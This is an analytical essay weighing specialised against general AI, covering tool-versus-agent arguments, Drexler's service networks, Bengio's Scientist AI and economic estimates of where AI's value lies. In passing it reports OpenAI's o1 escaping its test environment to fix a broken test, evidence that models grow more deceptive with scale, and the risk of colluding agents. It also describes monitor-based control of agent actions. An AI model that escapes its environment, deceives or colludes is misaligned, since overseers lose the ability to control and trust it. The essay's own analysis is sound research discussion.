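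The simplest argument for specialised systems is that many things people want from AI don't obviously require one machine that can do everything. Advocates list driverless cars, automated factories, cures for most diseases, longer lives and eventually settlements in space. They add that past inventions were specialised too. Cars and planes do different jobs, and even electricity needs separate devices to generate it, carry it and turn it into light or heat. These inventions produced a world that would look magical to someone from the 17th century, and there is little sign that specialised technology is near its limit.

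The argument holds only if people can reach each goal separately and the listed goals are a fair sample of everything AI could bring. The second premise is weaker. Someone listing the conceivable benefits of technology in 1700 might have included faster ships and bigger harvests, but not radio or general anaesthetics, and a list written today presumably has similar gaps.

This objection is weaker than it seems, because radio and anaesthetics are specialised technologies too. Benefits that nobody has thought of yet would increase the total, but they would also increase the part that specialised systems could deliver. The share that specialised systems could deliver falls only if these benefits depend more on generality than the listed ones do. Some advocates of the list accept that a superintelligence could do many things that no network of specialised systems could. They make a weaker claim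 than Yampolskiy's, that the network would make the world far better than it is now.

The history also leaves out the general intelligence of the people who invented those machines. Scientists decided that protein folding was worth solving, gathered the known structures that AlphaFold learned from, and worked out what to do with its predictions. Critics therefore object that without general AI, nobody would know which questions to ask or which specialised systems to build. Advocates of specialised systems answer that an AGI at roughly human level would be no better at this than human researchers. That may be true of any single question, but a laboratory with AGI could run as many copies as its computers allowed, and so ask far more questions.

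### Human experts with better tools

In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre argues that progress in medicine and physics doesn't require a server farm full of digital geniuses, because the world already has millions of human ones and AI tools can help them do more. He adds that people have barely begun to use existing AI systems, and that some of the most capable are narrow, such as those for speech recognition and scientific prediction. He concludes that "Tool AI" can deliver almost everything people want without AGI.

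Aguirre's tools are a much wider class than Yampolskiy's domain experts. Aguirre classifies systems by whether they are autonomous, general and highly capable. A bot that bids in auctions is only autonomous, a small language model is only general, and the Go program AlphaGo is only highly capable. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and more dangerous, but people may still be able to manage them. He would prohibit only systems with all three. A highly capable general system that answers questions without acting therefore counts as a tool, as does a general system with human-level rather than superhuman abilities. This makes his claim easier to defend than Yampolskiy's, but it also means that he could be right even if Yampolskiy is wrong. If the cures come from a general question-answering system, they don't count towards the share of benefits that specialised AI delivers.

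Aguirre's argument also depends on people being able to control the tools. He wants developers to state the probability that a tool will exceed its limits and to justify the figure, as engineers do for other machines that can kill people. The best justification would be a mathematical proof, for example that a person can always switch the system off. Programmers can currently prove only simple properties of short programs. He hopes that AI will help them prove much more, but calls this very ambitious.

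He concedes that curing all diseases will take longer without AGI, and that this is a real drawback. He still thinks it is better to wait, because humanity can build AGI later, once it is safe, and "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". Whether that is true depends on how long the wait is. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or roughly one in thirteen of those now alive, would die during a ten-year wait, and more than three billion would die during a fifty-year wait. Better tools would save some of them, but "almost everyone" is accurate only if the wait lasts years rather than decades, and nobody has shown that AGI could be proved safe that soon.

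The other difficulty is that human experts are slow, and somebody has to join up the work of all the separate tools. The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains this through Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If tools make a fraction f of a job k times faster and leave the rest alone, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

times faster. However large k is, the gain never exceeds 1/(1 − f). If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a share-trading system, no improvement to the software can make it more than twice as fast.

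But the same law also limits general systems wherever the slow step is physical. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a new drug takes three years to design, one year of planning and coordination, and six years of clinical trials. Specialised tools cut the design work to a tenth, which shortens the project from ten years to 7.3. A general system also removes the year of planning and coordination, which shortens it to 6.3. Specialised tools therefore account for 73% of the total time saved. The share is only 47% for a software project with five months of coding, five months of planning and coordination, and no trials, if specialised tools cut the coding to a tenth and a general system also removes the planning and coordination. So Aguirre's argument is strongest in fields where experiments limit the speed of progress, provided that a general system could not find a way to avoid the experiments.

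### Tools and agents

Aguirre's idea of a tool has a predecessor in Holden Karnofsky's 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, later renamed MIRI. The LessWrong post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the relevant part. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, uses Google Maps as his example. The program scores possible routes by distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A driver who dislikes it can change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

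In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would maximise some measure, given the data, but the tool then displays the result while the agent carries out the action. Wherever programmers can separate these two steps, they can build the tool instead of the agent. He thought this would hold for AGI too, and that an AGI in "tool mode" could be extraordinarily useful while being far safer than an agent. He was therefore defending general systems that don't act, and said little about specialised ones.

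Critics replied that Google Maps is a poor guide to anything as complex as a general intelligence. Anyone can check whether a route goes through a lake, but a plan for a new vaccine or a national budget might have a flaw that only an expert could find, or that nobody could. Gwern's essay cites the point by Stuart Armstrong, a researcher on AI risk, that the tool's summary may omit the drawback people would have cared about. People also check a tool less as they come to trust it, so the safeguard weakens as the tool improves.

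The post *Tools want to become agents* argues that if an owner asks a tool AI for the best way to achieve a goal with the available resources, the best plan is likely to involve letting the AI act. The AI is one of those resources, and it is probably better at carrying out plans than anything else the owner has. The post calls this a somewhat weaker argument than a related one about other AI designs. The owner can refuse to let the AI act, but must then settle for a plan that the tool rates as worse.

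Gwern argues that most owners will not keep accepting the drawbacks of a human step. They want results rather than advice, and a firm that removes the human step will beat one that keeps it. His best example is the history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By the early 2000s, players mainly picked among moves that programs suggested. From around 2007, human mistakes, even slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mostly by preparing openings in advance.

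He also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because choosing actions helps a system learn. A medical trial that can stop as soon as the evidence is clear often needs only a fraction of the patients that a fixed design does. Similarly, an AI that can choose its own training examples, adjust its own design or look something up will learn more from the same resources. He offers a short proof that the best agent at least matches the best tool, since an agent can choose to only answer questions and so perform exactly as a tool would. As he notes, this assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

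Some of these actions involve agency only in a weak sense. Gwern includes "attention", a mechanism by which a neural network gives more weight to the relevant parts of its input, but a protein-folding program can use attention without pursuing anything in the outside world. Defenders of tools add that most of a modern system's ability comes from learning to predict fixed data, and that the agent is a comparatively small addition. This doesn't answer the commercial argument, since people may add the agent anyway.

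Developers may also create agents unintentionally. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that systems tend to behave more like agents as developers train them to be more effective. Its examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. If this is right, Karnofsky's two steps cannot be separated, because no programmer wrote them as separate steps.

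Gwern's clearest examples are trading programs, chess programs and military drones, which all became more autonomous but stayed specialised. The pressure Gwern describes turns specialised tools into specialised agents, which Yampolskiy's definition permits. It pushes towards general systems only in jobs where acting well requires broad ability, which probably include running a company or a research group.

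### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argues that a large collection of AI services could cover every task people might give to an AGI, with no single system having to do everything. He calls this comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a part. Some services coordinate others, and some build new ones. Those that build new services would interpret a client's request, ask for clarification, suggest a design, test the result, monitor it in use and upgrade it. AI development could therefore speed itself up without any system rewriting itself.

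Translation is his main example of a bounded job. Knowing history, chemistry and psychology helps a translator, so the best translation service might have superhuman knowledge of the world. But its task is still only to take in one text and produce another, and training it harder for quality and efficiency focuses its computation on translating. A system with broad knowledge can therefore still have a narrow task, a distinction that is lost if specialised systems are defined by their training data.

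Drexler also describes how software could match tasks to services. Developers would represent each task and each service as a point in the same mathematical space, with similar tasks close together. The coordinating software would then look for the services nearest to a new request. Search methods of this kind can already pick out about a hundred near matches from over ten million points in milliseconds, and the retailer Alibaba uses one to recommend products. If no existing service were close enough, a slower service would train a new system for the task. If that failed, an AI research service would work on the problem.

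The proposal outlines how a collection of specialised services could be as capable as an AGI, but it doesn't show that people can do without generality. Drexler writes that the "C" in his abbreviation, CAIS, is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI, and that a full set of integrated services would itself be general artificial intelligence. He means to replace the single agent that has its own goals. By Yampolskiy's test, a network that can take on a new domain by building a service for it is general, even if every part is specialised.

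A hundred specialised systems have 4,950 possible pairings, and nobody will build a separate link for each. A central coordinator needs only a hundred links, but it must be competent enough in all hundred domains to break a problem up, send each part to the right system and detect when two answers conflict. Either a general system or people must do this job, and if people do it, Amdahl's law again limits the speed.

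Drexler expects people to keep control of the most important decisions. In trading and war, fast reactions are a large advantage, which creates a strong incentive to hand tactical control to machines. The incentive is weaker for strategic decisions, because they are slower, people can evaluate advice before acting on it, and mistakes do more harm. This is a reasonable answer to part of Gwern's argument, but it holds only while strategic decisions stay slow. If a company's rivals revised their strategy every hour, its incentive to hand over strategic control might be much stronger.

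Drexler does not claim that the network would be safe in itself. He sees no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and the services he describes include building dangerous agents. He expects someone to build AGI agents unless others actively prevent it, though he hopes advanced services would help contain them. According to the post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he later stressed that he was not dismissing concerns about agents, whose importance he called "assumed, not debated". So a government that wanted the benefits of his network without AGI would have to restrict what clients can ask the network to build.

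### Choosing one domain

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that specialisation would be the better choice even if AGI posed no danger. They start by questioning whether human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest human chess player ever, they note, but it is not especially hard to write a program that beats him. They conclude that humans only seem general because they judge themselves on the tasks that evolution and culture prepared them for, and can't see which abilities they lack.

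They then appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. For example, suppose someone has seen the first two digits of a three-digit sequence of 0s and 1s. If all sequences are equally likely, the last digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so no method of predicting it can beat a coin toss. A method does better only when the sequences follow a pattern and the method suits that pattern.

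The theorem rules out a system that is best at every possible problem, but it has much less bearing on AGI in the usual sense, because the problems people care about are not a random selection of all possible problems. They share physics, language, logic and human habits. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has similarly objected that critics like LeCun confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but a machine that could handle the same fraction could do people's jobs.

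Their more practical argument is about limited resources. A system that spreads its capacity over unrelated tasks has less for each, and tasks can interfere with one another during training, which researchers call negative transfer. They write that nobody should expect the AI that folds proteins to fold the laundry too. But they accept that joint training can help when tasks share an underlying structure, and how much it helps depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten tasks takes ten units of training. If nothing carries over between tasks, ten specialists and one generalist both need 100 units. If eight of the ten units are the same for every task, specialists trained separately still need 100 in total, but the generalist needs only 28, which is eight for the common part and two more for each task.

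Goldfeder and colleagues point out that many large models already specialise internally, by sending each query to only some parts of the network. They see this as an admission that specialisation works better. They may well be right, but this doesn't help the case for restricting general systems, because users still get a single general-purpose product.

The best-known objection to building AI for one domain is the "bitter lesson", which the computer scientist Rich Sutton described in a 2019 essay of that name. Sutton argued that methods that improve with more computing power have tended to beat methods that rely on experts' knowledge of the problem. On this view, laboratories that build their understanding of chemistry into a chemistry program will lose to laboratories that train a large model by a general method. Goldfeder and colleagues accept the lesson but say it is compatible with specialisation.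 They argue that as computing power grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a protein-folding system, but the system will still do better if it concentrates on proteins.

This distinction is a good one. Sutton's lesson, as he stated it, doesn't count against specialised systems, because a company can apply the most general learning method available to a single domain. But a specialised system can use extra computing power only if its domain has enough data to learn from, and many domains don't. In those domains, a model that has also learned from everything else may do better than the specialised one. How often that happens has to be measured, because it can't be worked out from the theory.

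Specialised systems also take human effort to build and run. In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, a monograph on systems that adjust themselves, Kriuk (2026) accepts that a specialist will outperform any general system per unit of computing power on a stable, well-understood task. But people have to design, tune and maintain it, and he lists well over a dozen kinds of choice, from the model family to the rule for stopping training. That effort is worthwhile when tasks are few and long-lasting, but not when they are numerous and short-lived. The world probably contains a few hundred problems like protein folding, which justify a dedicated system, and an enormous number of small ones, like sorting out one company's invoices, which don't. Even if specialists were best at every task, they could deliver well under the whole benefit, because nobody would build one for most tasks.

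Goldfeder and colleagues ultimately want a system that is hardly specialised. Their "superhuman adaptable intelligence" can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would judge it by how quickly it learns new skills, and they expect several kinds of model to contribute to it. Such a system might specialise for each task it takes up, but if it can learn to work in new domains without being redesigned, it counts as general by Yampolskiy's test. The paper is a much stronger argument for specialised products than for giving up the research that leads to general systems.

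### Where the redesign test breaks

All of these arguments depend on where the line falls between specialised and general systems. Under Yampolskiy's test, foundation models are clearly general, because users can prompt them to work in a new domain without redesigning them.

The test works less well when switching takes some effort. A company can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples, without changing its architecture. DeepMind used the same learning method for Go, chess and shogi, but trained AlphaZero separately for each game. Whether these changes amount to a redesign depends on how "redesign" is defined. The test also leaves unclear who does the switching. The manufacturer of a contract-summarising product could make it do other tasks by deleting a paragraph of instructions, even though a customer may be unable to.

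One fix is to replace the yes-or-no question with a cost threshold, so that a system counts as general if someone with access to it could make it competent in a new domain for less than, say, 1% of what it cost to build. The 1% is arbitrary, but the rule makes clear who adapts the system, how well it must then perform and how much work is allowed. A system that needs only prompting or, in most cases, fine-tuning would count as general, while one that must be retrained from scratch, like AlphaZero, would not. A system's classification could still change if adapting it becomes cheaper.

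Kriuk instead defines a system as narrow in a given setting if a person has to change it from outside whenever the setting changes in a way that matters. If the system makes the change itself, it is less narrow. Narrowness on this definition comes in degrees, so a system that needs a hundred human interventions is narrower than one that needs ten. Kriuk counts prompting as a human intervention, and so concludes that foundation models are mostly narrow.

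He measures this with an index. If h is the average number of settings that people must choose for each task, hₘₐₓ the number for a specialist tuned by hand, and ρ the system's performance as a fraction of that specialist's, the index is

(1 − h/hₘₐₓ) × ρ.

Suppose the specialist needs people to make 50 choices, while a foundation model needs them to make 5 and performs 90% as well. The foundation model scores 0.9 for removing 90% of the choices, multiplied by 0.9 for its relative performance, which gives 0.81. The specialist scores zero however well it performs, because people made all its choices.

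The two definitions disagree about some important cases.

| System | Yampolskiy's redesign test | Kriuk's definition |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Specialised | Narrow |
| A solver that tunes itself to each equation of one type | Specialised | Not narrow, within that type |
| A foundation model that people prompt | General | Mostly narrow |
| The same model in a program that writes its own prompts | General | Less narrow |

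Yampolskiy and Kriuk disagree because Yampolskiy's test is about a system's range, while Kriuk's definition is about who does the adapting. Kriuk says that a very capable system can be very narrow. A chatbot that could help with both virology and computer intrusion would be narrow by Kriuk's definition as long as a person typed the requests. Anyone who combined that definition with Yampolskiy's claim could report that narrow AI delivers nearly all the benefits, but only by counting ChatGPT as narrow. The redesign test is the better of the two for estimating narrow AI's share of the benefits, once someone defines what counts as a redesign.

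Kriuk's definition is more useful for one kind of danger. The last two rows of the table have the same model but differ in a short program that feeds the model's output back to it, and therefore in the amount of human involvement. A rule based only on the model's range would not capture this difference.

### A general system that is not an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a system that would have the range of a foundation model without being an agent. They argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, "affordances" (ways to act on the world) and goals, and that removing any one of these should remove most of the risk that people lose control. Specialised systems limit intelligence to one area, whereas Scientist AI would keep broad intelligence but have no goals and be able only to give answers.

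It would have two parts. A world model would produce theories that might explain the available observations and assign each theory a probability. An inference machine would then combine the theories to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. The system would keep no memory between questions that could sustain a plan. It would answer some questions as if it did not exist, so that it could not use an election forecast, for instance, to influence the result.

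The safety argument relies on each question having one correct answer, given the evidence. A simpler case shows the idea. Suppose the evidence supports a probability p that a drug works, the system reports q, and training rewards it with ln q if the drug works and ln(1 − q) if it doesn't. Its expected reward is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q),

which is highest when q = p. If p is 30%, any report other than 30% scores worse, so a perfectly trained system has no room to shade its answer for some purpose of its own. A chess program, by contrast, prefers one outcome in its world, a win, to another.

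Training is never perfect in practice, and Bengio and colleagues treat the resulting errors as a central problem. They expect more computing power to bring their proposed system closer to the correct answer, but they cite evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as developers train them with more computing power. Their less ambitious short-term plan is to fine-tune an existing model to estimate how harmful another system's proposed action might be, and to block the action if the estimate is too high.

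Gwern's objection that a system learns better when it can act also applies to this design. Bengio and colleagues answer that probabilities are enough to design good experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely. One experiment would give the same result under both, while another would give opposite results. The system's predictions show that the second experiment is worth doing, and a scientist can do it. This keeps much of the advantage of adaptive learning, but people or other machines still have to carry out the experiments, so it may be slower than an agent that runs its own laboratory.

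A user can also turn Scientist AI, which is designed to have no goals, into an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how somebody could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some aim, carry out the answer with ordinary software and feed in the result. They suggest using a second copy of the system to refuse dangerous questions, but say that laws and treaties would be necessary too. So the proposal requires training that produces a system without goals, performance good enough that people don't switch to agents, and some control over what users build around it.

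Scientist AI is general by the redesign test, so its benefits don't count towards the specialised share. But it could make specialised systems much easier to build. Bengio and colleagues note that developers can distil a narrow system from a general one by training a smaller model to reproduce the larger one's answers in a single area. That would help with the many small tasks for which nobody can afford to build a specialised system from scratch. A driving system or a laboratory robot made this way could still be an agent, but it would have limited knowledge and few possible actions, and the general system could check the actions it proposed. Bengio and colleagues warn that several such agents might still collude.

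Specialised systems can be distilled from a general one, so the share of AI's benefits that specialised systems can deliver is ambiguous. The share excludes distilled systems if it covers only what specialised systems could deliver in a world that never built a general one. Counting everything that specialised systems deliver in use could make the share much higher, but some laboratory must then build the general system and keep it secure.

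## Estimates of where the economic value lies

Yampolskiy's favourite examples of what specialised systems can do are protein folding and cures for cancer, both of which come from research. If most of AI's value lies in research, a modest number of excellent research tools could deliver most of the benefits. Several heads of AI companies put research first. Hassabis talks of curing all diseases and solving energy, and Sam Altman of OpenAI expects AI's effect on scientific progress to surpass everything else.

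Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) that this is probably wrong. Their first piece of evidence is growth accounting, which splits growth in output per hour worked among its causes. In the United States, output per hour grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Roughly half of that came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment for each worker. Another 0.8 points came from total factor productivity (TFP), the growth left over after economists account for equipment and labour. Private research and development contributed 0.2 points of TFP growth, and public research contributed about the same. Research therefore accounts for 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about a fifth.

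They also compare how more labour and more research would affect US output. Adding 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%, and they estimate that 1% more research raises it by about a fifth as much. On those figures, doubling labour would raise output by 52%, and doubling research would raise it by 9%. Even if research caused all TFP growth, an assumption they consider unsupported, doubling it would raise output by only 23%.

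A fifth may be too low an estimate of research's share. Firms buy new equipment partly because research has made it worth buying, but growth accounting attributes the resulting growth to the equipment. Counting the investment that research makes worthwhile could raise its share towards a half, which is its share of total factor productivity growth. A great deal of value would still come from outside research.

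But these figures do not estimate the share of AI's benefits that specialised systems could deliver, because such systems also work outside research. Most past automation came from machines that each do one job, such as the combine harvester. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) estimates that private business would have lost at least 87% of its total factor productivity growth since 1950 if machines had kept improving but had taken over no further tasks. The estimate is preliminary and relies on ChatGPT's judgement of which tasks machines had taken over by each decade. It falls to 57% under a stronger assumption about how much tasks depend on one another.

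### Whether a researcher's job needs a general system

Erdil and Barnett's second argument does concern generality. They took a list of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, from a US government survey of occupations, and judged that six require only abstract reasoning, including writing articles and applying for grants. Only one of the five most important tasks was among those six. The others involved work such as handling toxic materials safely, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They then had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, and the results were similar. To take over the whole job, an AI would have to use ordinary software, work with colleagues, handle equipment and keep a complex project coherent for months.

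A system that could do a scientist's whole job could also do most other jobs, and employers spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to transform ordinary work before it takes over science. If they are right, specialised systems can take over parts of a scientist's job but cannot revolutionise research by themselves. That would require a general system, whose largest economic value would lie outside research.

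The task labels are guesses, and some are debatable. For example, teaching students counts as pure abstract reasoning, but planning a study doesn't. Critics also expect AI to take over research, especially AI research, earlier than Erdil and Barnett do. Researchers are expensive, so replacing them is worthwhile even if the AI costs a lot to run. Research also tolerates mistakes better than surgery does, because one brilliant idea can make up for many bad ones. And AI companies know their own work best and face little regulation when they automate it. These are good reasons to question the predicted order of automation, but they barely support the case for specialised systems, because an automated AI researcher would need broad abilities and companies would probably use it to build more general systems.

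Another of the critics' objections gives more support to the case for specialised systems. They point out that Erdil and Barnett mostly treat a task as either automated or not, and say little about people and AI doing it together, which is the approach Aguirre favours. Erdil and Barnett's evidence against this approach is that decades of better laboratory equipment and programming tools have not caused an explosion in research. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises the theory behind such results, which is that steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks, as in Amdahl's law.

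### What automating one task is worth

Charles Jones applies the same idea to the whole economy and calls the bottlenecks weak links. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because rubber seals failed in the cold, and the quality of its other parts made no difference. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which ones to invert.

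Jones and Tonetti give a formula for the most extreme case, in which machines become infinitely good at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a fraction c of all costs, output is multiplied by

(1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes the limit in Amdahl's law, 1/(1 − c). Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3, which makes the bottlenecks tighter.

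Suppose a company's work consists of ten tasks that cost the same.

| Tasks done perfectly by machines | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 8 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 | No limit | No limit |

If production consists of ten equal tasks and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5, automating the first task raises output by at most 11%. Automating the ninth can double output, because it removes one of the two tasks still limiting production. Jones and Tonetti consider the effect of infinitely productive software on the US economy. Software is about 2% of GDP, so output would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5 and under 1% at σ = 0.3. If AI did every cognitive task infinitely well, and those tasks are a third of GDP, output would rise by about 19% at σ = 0.3.

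These gains are small partly because the formula doesn't account for people and equipment moving to other tasks when machines replace them. If they could all move to the remaining tasks without any loss, the 19% gain would become about 78%. The true figure is presumably between the two, since an accountant would need time to retrain as an electrician.

The table also shows that a list of what specialised systems can do is a poor guide to their share of the benefits. Suppose they can do eight of the ten tasks and general systems can do nine. At σ = 0.5, specialised systems raise output from 1 to 5 and general systems raise it from 1 to 10. The benefit share is then 4/9, or 44%, although specialised systems can do 89% of the tasks that general ones can. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, where each doubling of output is worth the same, the share is 70%. Measured in output, the share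 would be close to zero if general systems could do all ten tasks, and 100% if they too could do only eight.

So the share depends on which tasks remain after specialised systems have done what they can. Deciding which hypothesis to test would still need people or a general system. Other tasks are hard for both kinds of AI system, such as Jones and Tonetti's examples of running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. A general system without a capable robot is no better at rewiring than a specialised one, and some families may want a person to sit with the patient even if a robot could.

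Jones and Tonetti also simulate how automation might proceed. If AI continues the historical pattern, income per person in 2060 is only 13% above its current trend. For about 75 years, it makes no visible difference whether machines will eventually do every task or always leave 3% to people. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

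The simulations do not distinguish specialised from general systems, but they suggest how much economic gain might be lost by allowing only specialised ones. If specialised systems could keep up the pace of automation and would fail only at the last few tasks, the world would lose almost nothing for several generations in the slow simulation, but nearly all of the gain within a few decades in the fast one.

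Economists and AI researchers disagree about which case is more likely. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes the gap between their forecasts largely to economists' belief in bottlenecks. Bayesian Investor, replying to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), notes that Jones's fastest scenario now reaches 13% growth by 2040, but predicts at least 30%, expecting automation to come sooner than Jones assumes. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) argues that automating the last tasks removes the last bottlenecks, so it is hard to construct a scenario with full automation and no explosive growth. Jones accepts this argument but expects the last tasks to take a long time to automate. He also warns that harm may arrive sooner than the large gains, because an attacker needs to break only one link.

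### Health is worth more than its effect on output

Another objection to Erdil and Barnett is that output is the wrong measure. If AI cured cancer, the survivors would work longer and GDP would rise a little, but that isn't why people want a cure.

Economists value longer lives by looking at what people pay to avoid small risks of death. If people on average will pay $10,000 to remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, they value a "statistical life" at $10 million, the figure Jones used in a talk in May 2026. *The Value of Health and Longevity* (Murphy and Topel, 2005) used this method and found that Americans' longer lives added about $3.2 trillion a year to national wealth between 1970 and 2000. This gain, which GDP did not count, equalled about half of average GDP over the period. The paper also estimated that a 1% fall in cancer deaths would be worth nearly $500 billion, and that a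 cure, if one is possible, would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans (quoted in Econlib, 2005).

That is roughly four times US output in 2005. For comparison, a permanent 19% gain in output is worth just under five years of output, discounted at 4% a year after allowing for growth. On these rough figures, a cure for one group of diseases is worth nearly as much as the weak-links formula gives for automating every cognitive task in the economy.

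Counting health could therefore change the answer to whether specialised systems can deliver most of AI's benefits. Suppose, for illustration, that they can deliver 20% of AI's possible gain in output and 70% of its possible gain in health. If the two gains are equally valuable, specialised systems can deliver 45% of the total benefit. If the health gain is worth three times as much as the output gain, they can deliver 58%, which fits Yampolskiy's claim of "most".

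Nobody has established the 70% figure. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) suggests that health gains may matter more than growth, and that one of AI's strengths is drawing on vast knowledge to solve well-defined problems. Specialised systems suit such problems well. But Erdil and Barnett claim that even medical progress will come mainly from automating work outside research, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. If so, some of the health gains also depend on broad automation.

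The valuations are also sensitive to their assumptions. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) uses changes in the value of a statistical life to estimate how much better off Americans have become. Its calculation suggests that the value of a lifetime has risen more than fivefold since 1940, while conventional methods suggest it has roughly doubled. But if the correct interest rate is four percentage points higher than the one the paper uses, the same method implies a fall of more than half. GDP leaves out a large part of what people want from AI, but the size of that part is uncertain.

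### Slow adoption

A system that can do a task brings no benefit until people use it. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The paper separates the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products by people and firms. Each happens at its own speed, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the large economic effects to take decades, as those of electricity did. The same applies to specialised systems such as driverless cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after the US military held a race for them in 2005.

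If adoption sets the pace, building a more capable system now brings less benefit in the near term. In the earlier break-even formula, if the existing world is valued at L = 400, AI's total benefit is B = 100 and the benefit share is 60%, the break-even risk is 40/500, or 8%. If slow adoption means only 30% of the benefit from either kind of AI arrives in the period under consideration, the share stays at 60% but the break-even risk drops to 12/430, or just under 3%. The danger may come sooner than the benefit, since a laboratory could lose control of a system that few customers have adopted.

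General systems might also speed up adoption, because a firm that has learned to use one for its letters can try it on its invoices without buying and installing another product. That would lower specialised AI's share of the economic value.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not see any of this as a case for a ban. They think people can keep control of advanced AI without drastic policies, consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and argue that drastic interventions would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

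### Estimates by type of AI, and what buyers pay for

Some economists estimate the effect of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, separately from other AI. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) multiplies the share of economic activity that the tools affect by the percentage they cut from its costs. For example, if the tools affect 10% of activity and cut costs there by 20%, productivity rises by 2%, or about 0.2 percentage points a year over a decade. The paper also estimates that in 42% of current jobs, generative AI could automate at least half of the activities.

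Published results from this kind of calculation vary widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the next decade, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points.

However, "generative" is a poor proxy for "general", because a program that only designs new proteins is generative but specialised. The 42% also measures only how many jobs the tools could affect, not how much of the same work a collection of specialised programs could have done.

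Customers' purchases are more direct evidence. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell general models. Erdil and Barnett predicted that automating ordinary office tasks would be more profitable than building models to assist elite scientists. Sales of general models show that buyers value having one product for many jobs, but customers can choose only among existing products, so specialised tools that nobody has built might have done those jobs too.

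Revenue is also a bad measure of benefit. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earns $100,000 a year with a $20,000-a-year AI service that costs its provider almost nothing to run. If the employee finds equally productive work elsewhere, society gains about $100,000 of output a year. If the employee never works again, society produces no more than before, and the firm and the AI company gain only what the employee loses. The AI company's revenue is $20,000 a year in both cases.

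Revenue can also understate benefits. Jones explains that computing's share of US GDP has stayed at a few per cent since the 1980s, even though computers are now everywhere, because their prices fell so fast. Revenue is an especially poor measure of research's value because, as Erdil and Barnett note, most of that value goes to people other than the company that paid for it. A specialised system whose results are free to every laboratory in the world, as AlphaFold's predicted protein structures are, may be worth a great deal even if it earns little.

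## Tests of specialised and general systems on the same tasks

The direct way to find out whether a specialised or a general system does the work better is to score both on the same task, since sales figures show only which systems people buy. Any lead the general system has is part of the extra benefit that must justify its extra risk.

Researchers have run many tests of specialised and general systems on the same tasks in medicine, some in robotics, and few in mathematics, weather forecasting or protein structure prediction. The label "specialised" can be misleading, because several of the systems described that way are language models with some tuning and a professional library to search.

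### Doctors' questions

*Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes an early result that favoured general models. In 2023, the Medprompt project used prompting alone to get a general model to match or beat models tuned for medicine on standard medical tests. The researchers gave the model worked examples similar to each question, had it write out its reasoning, and shuffled the answer options over several attempts.

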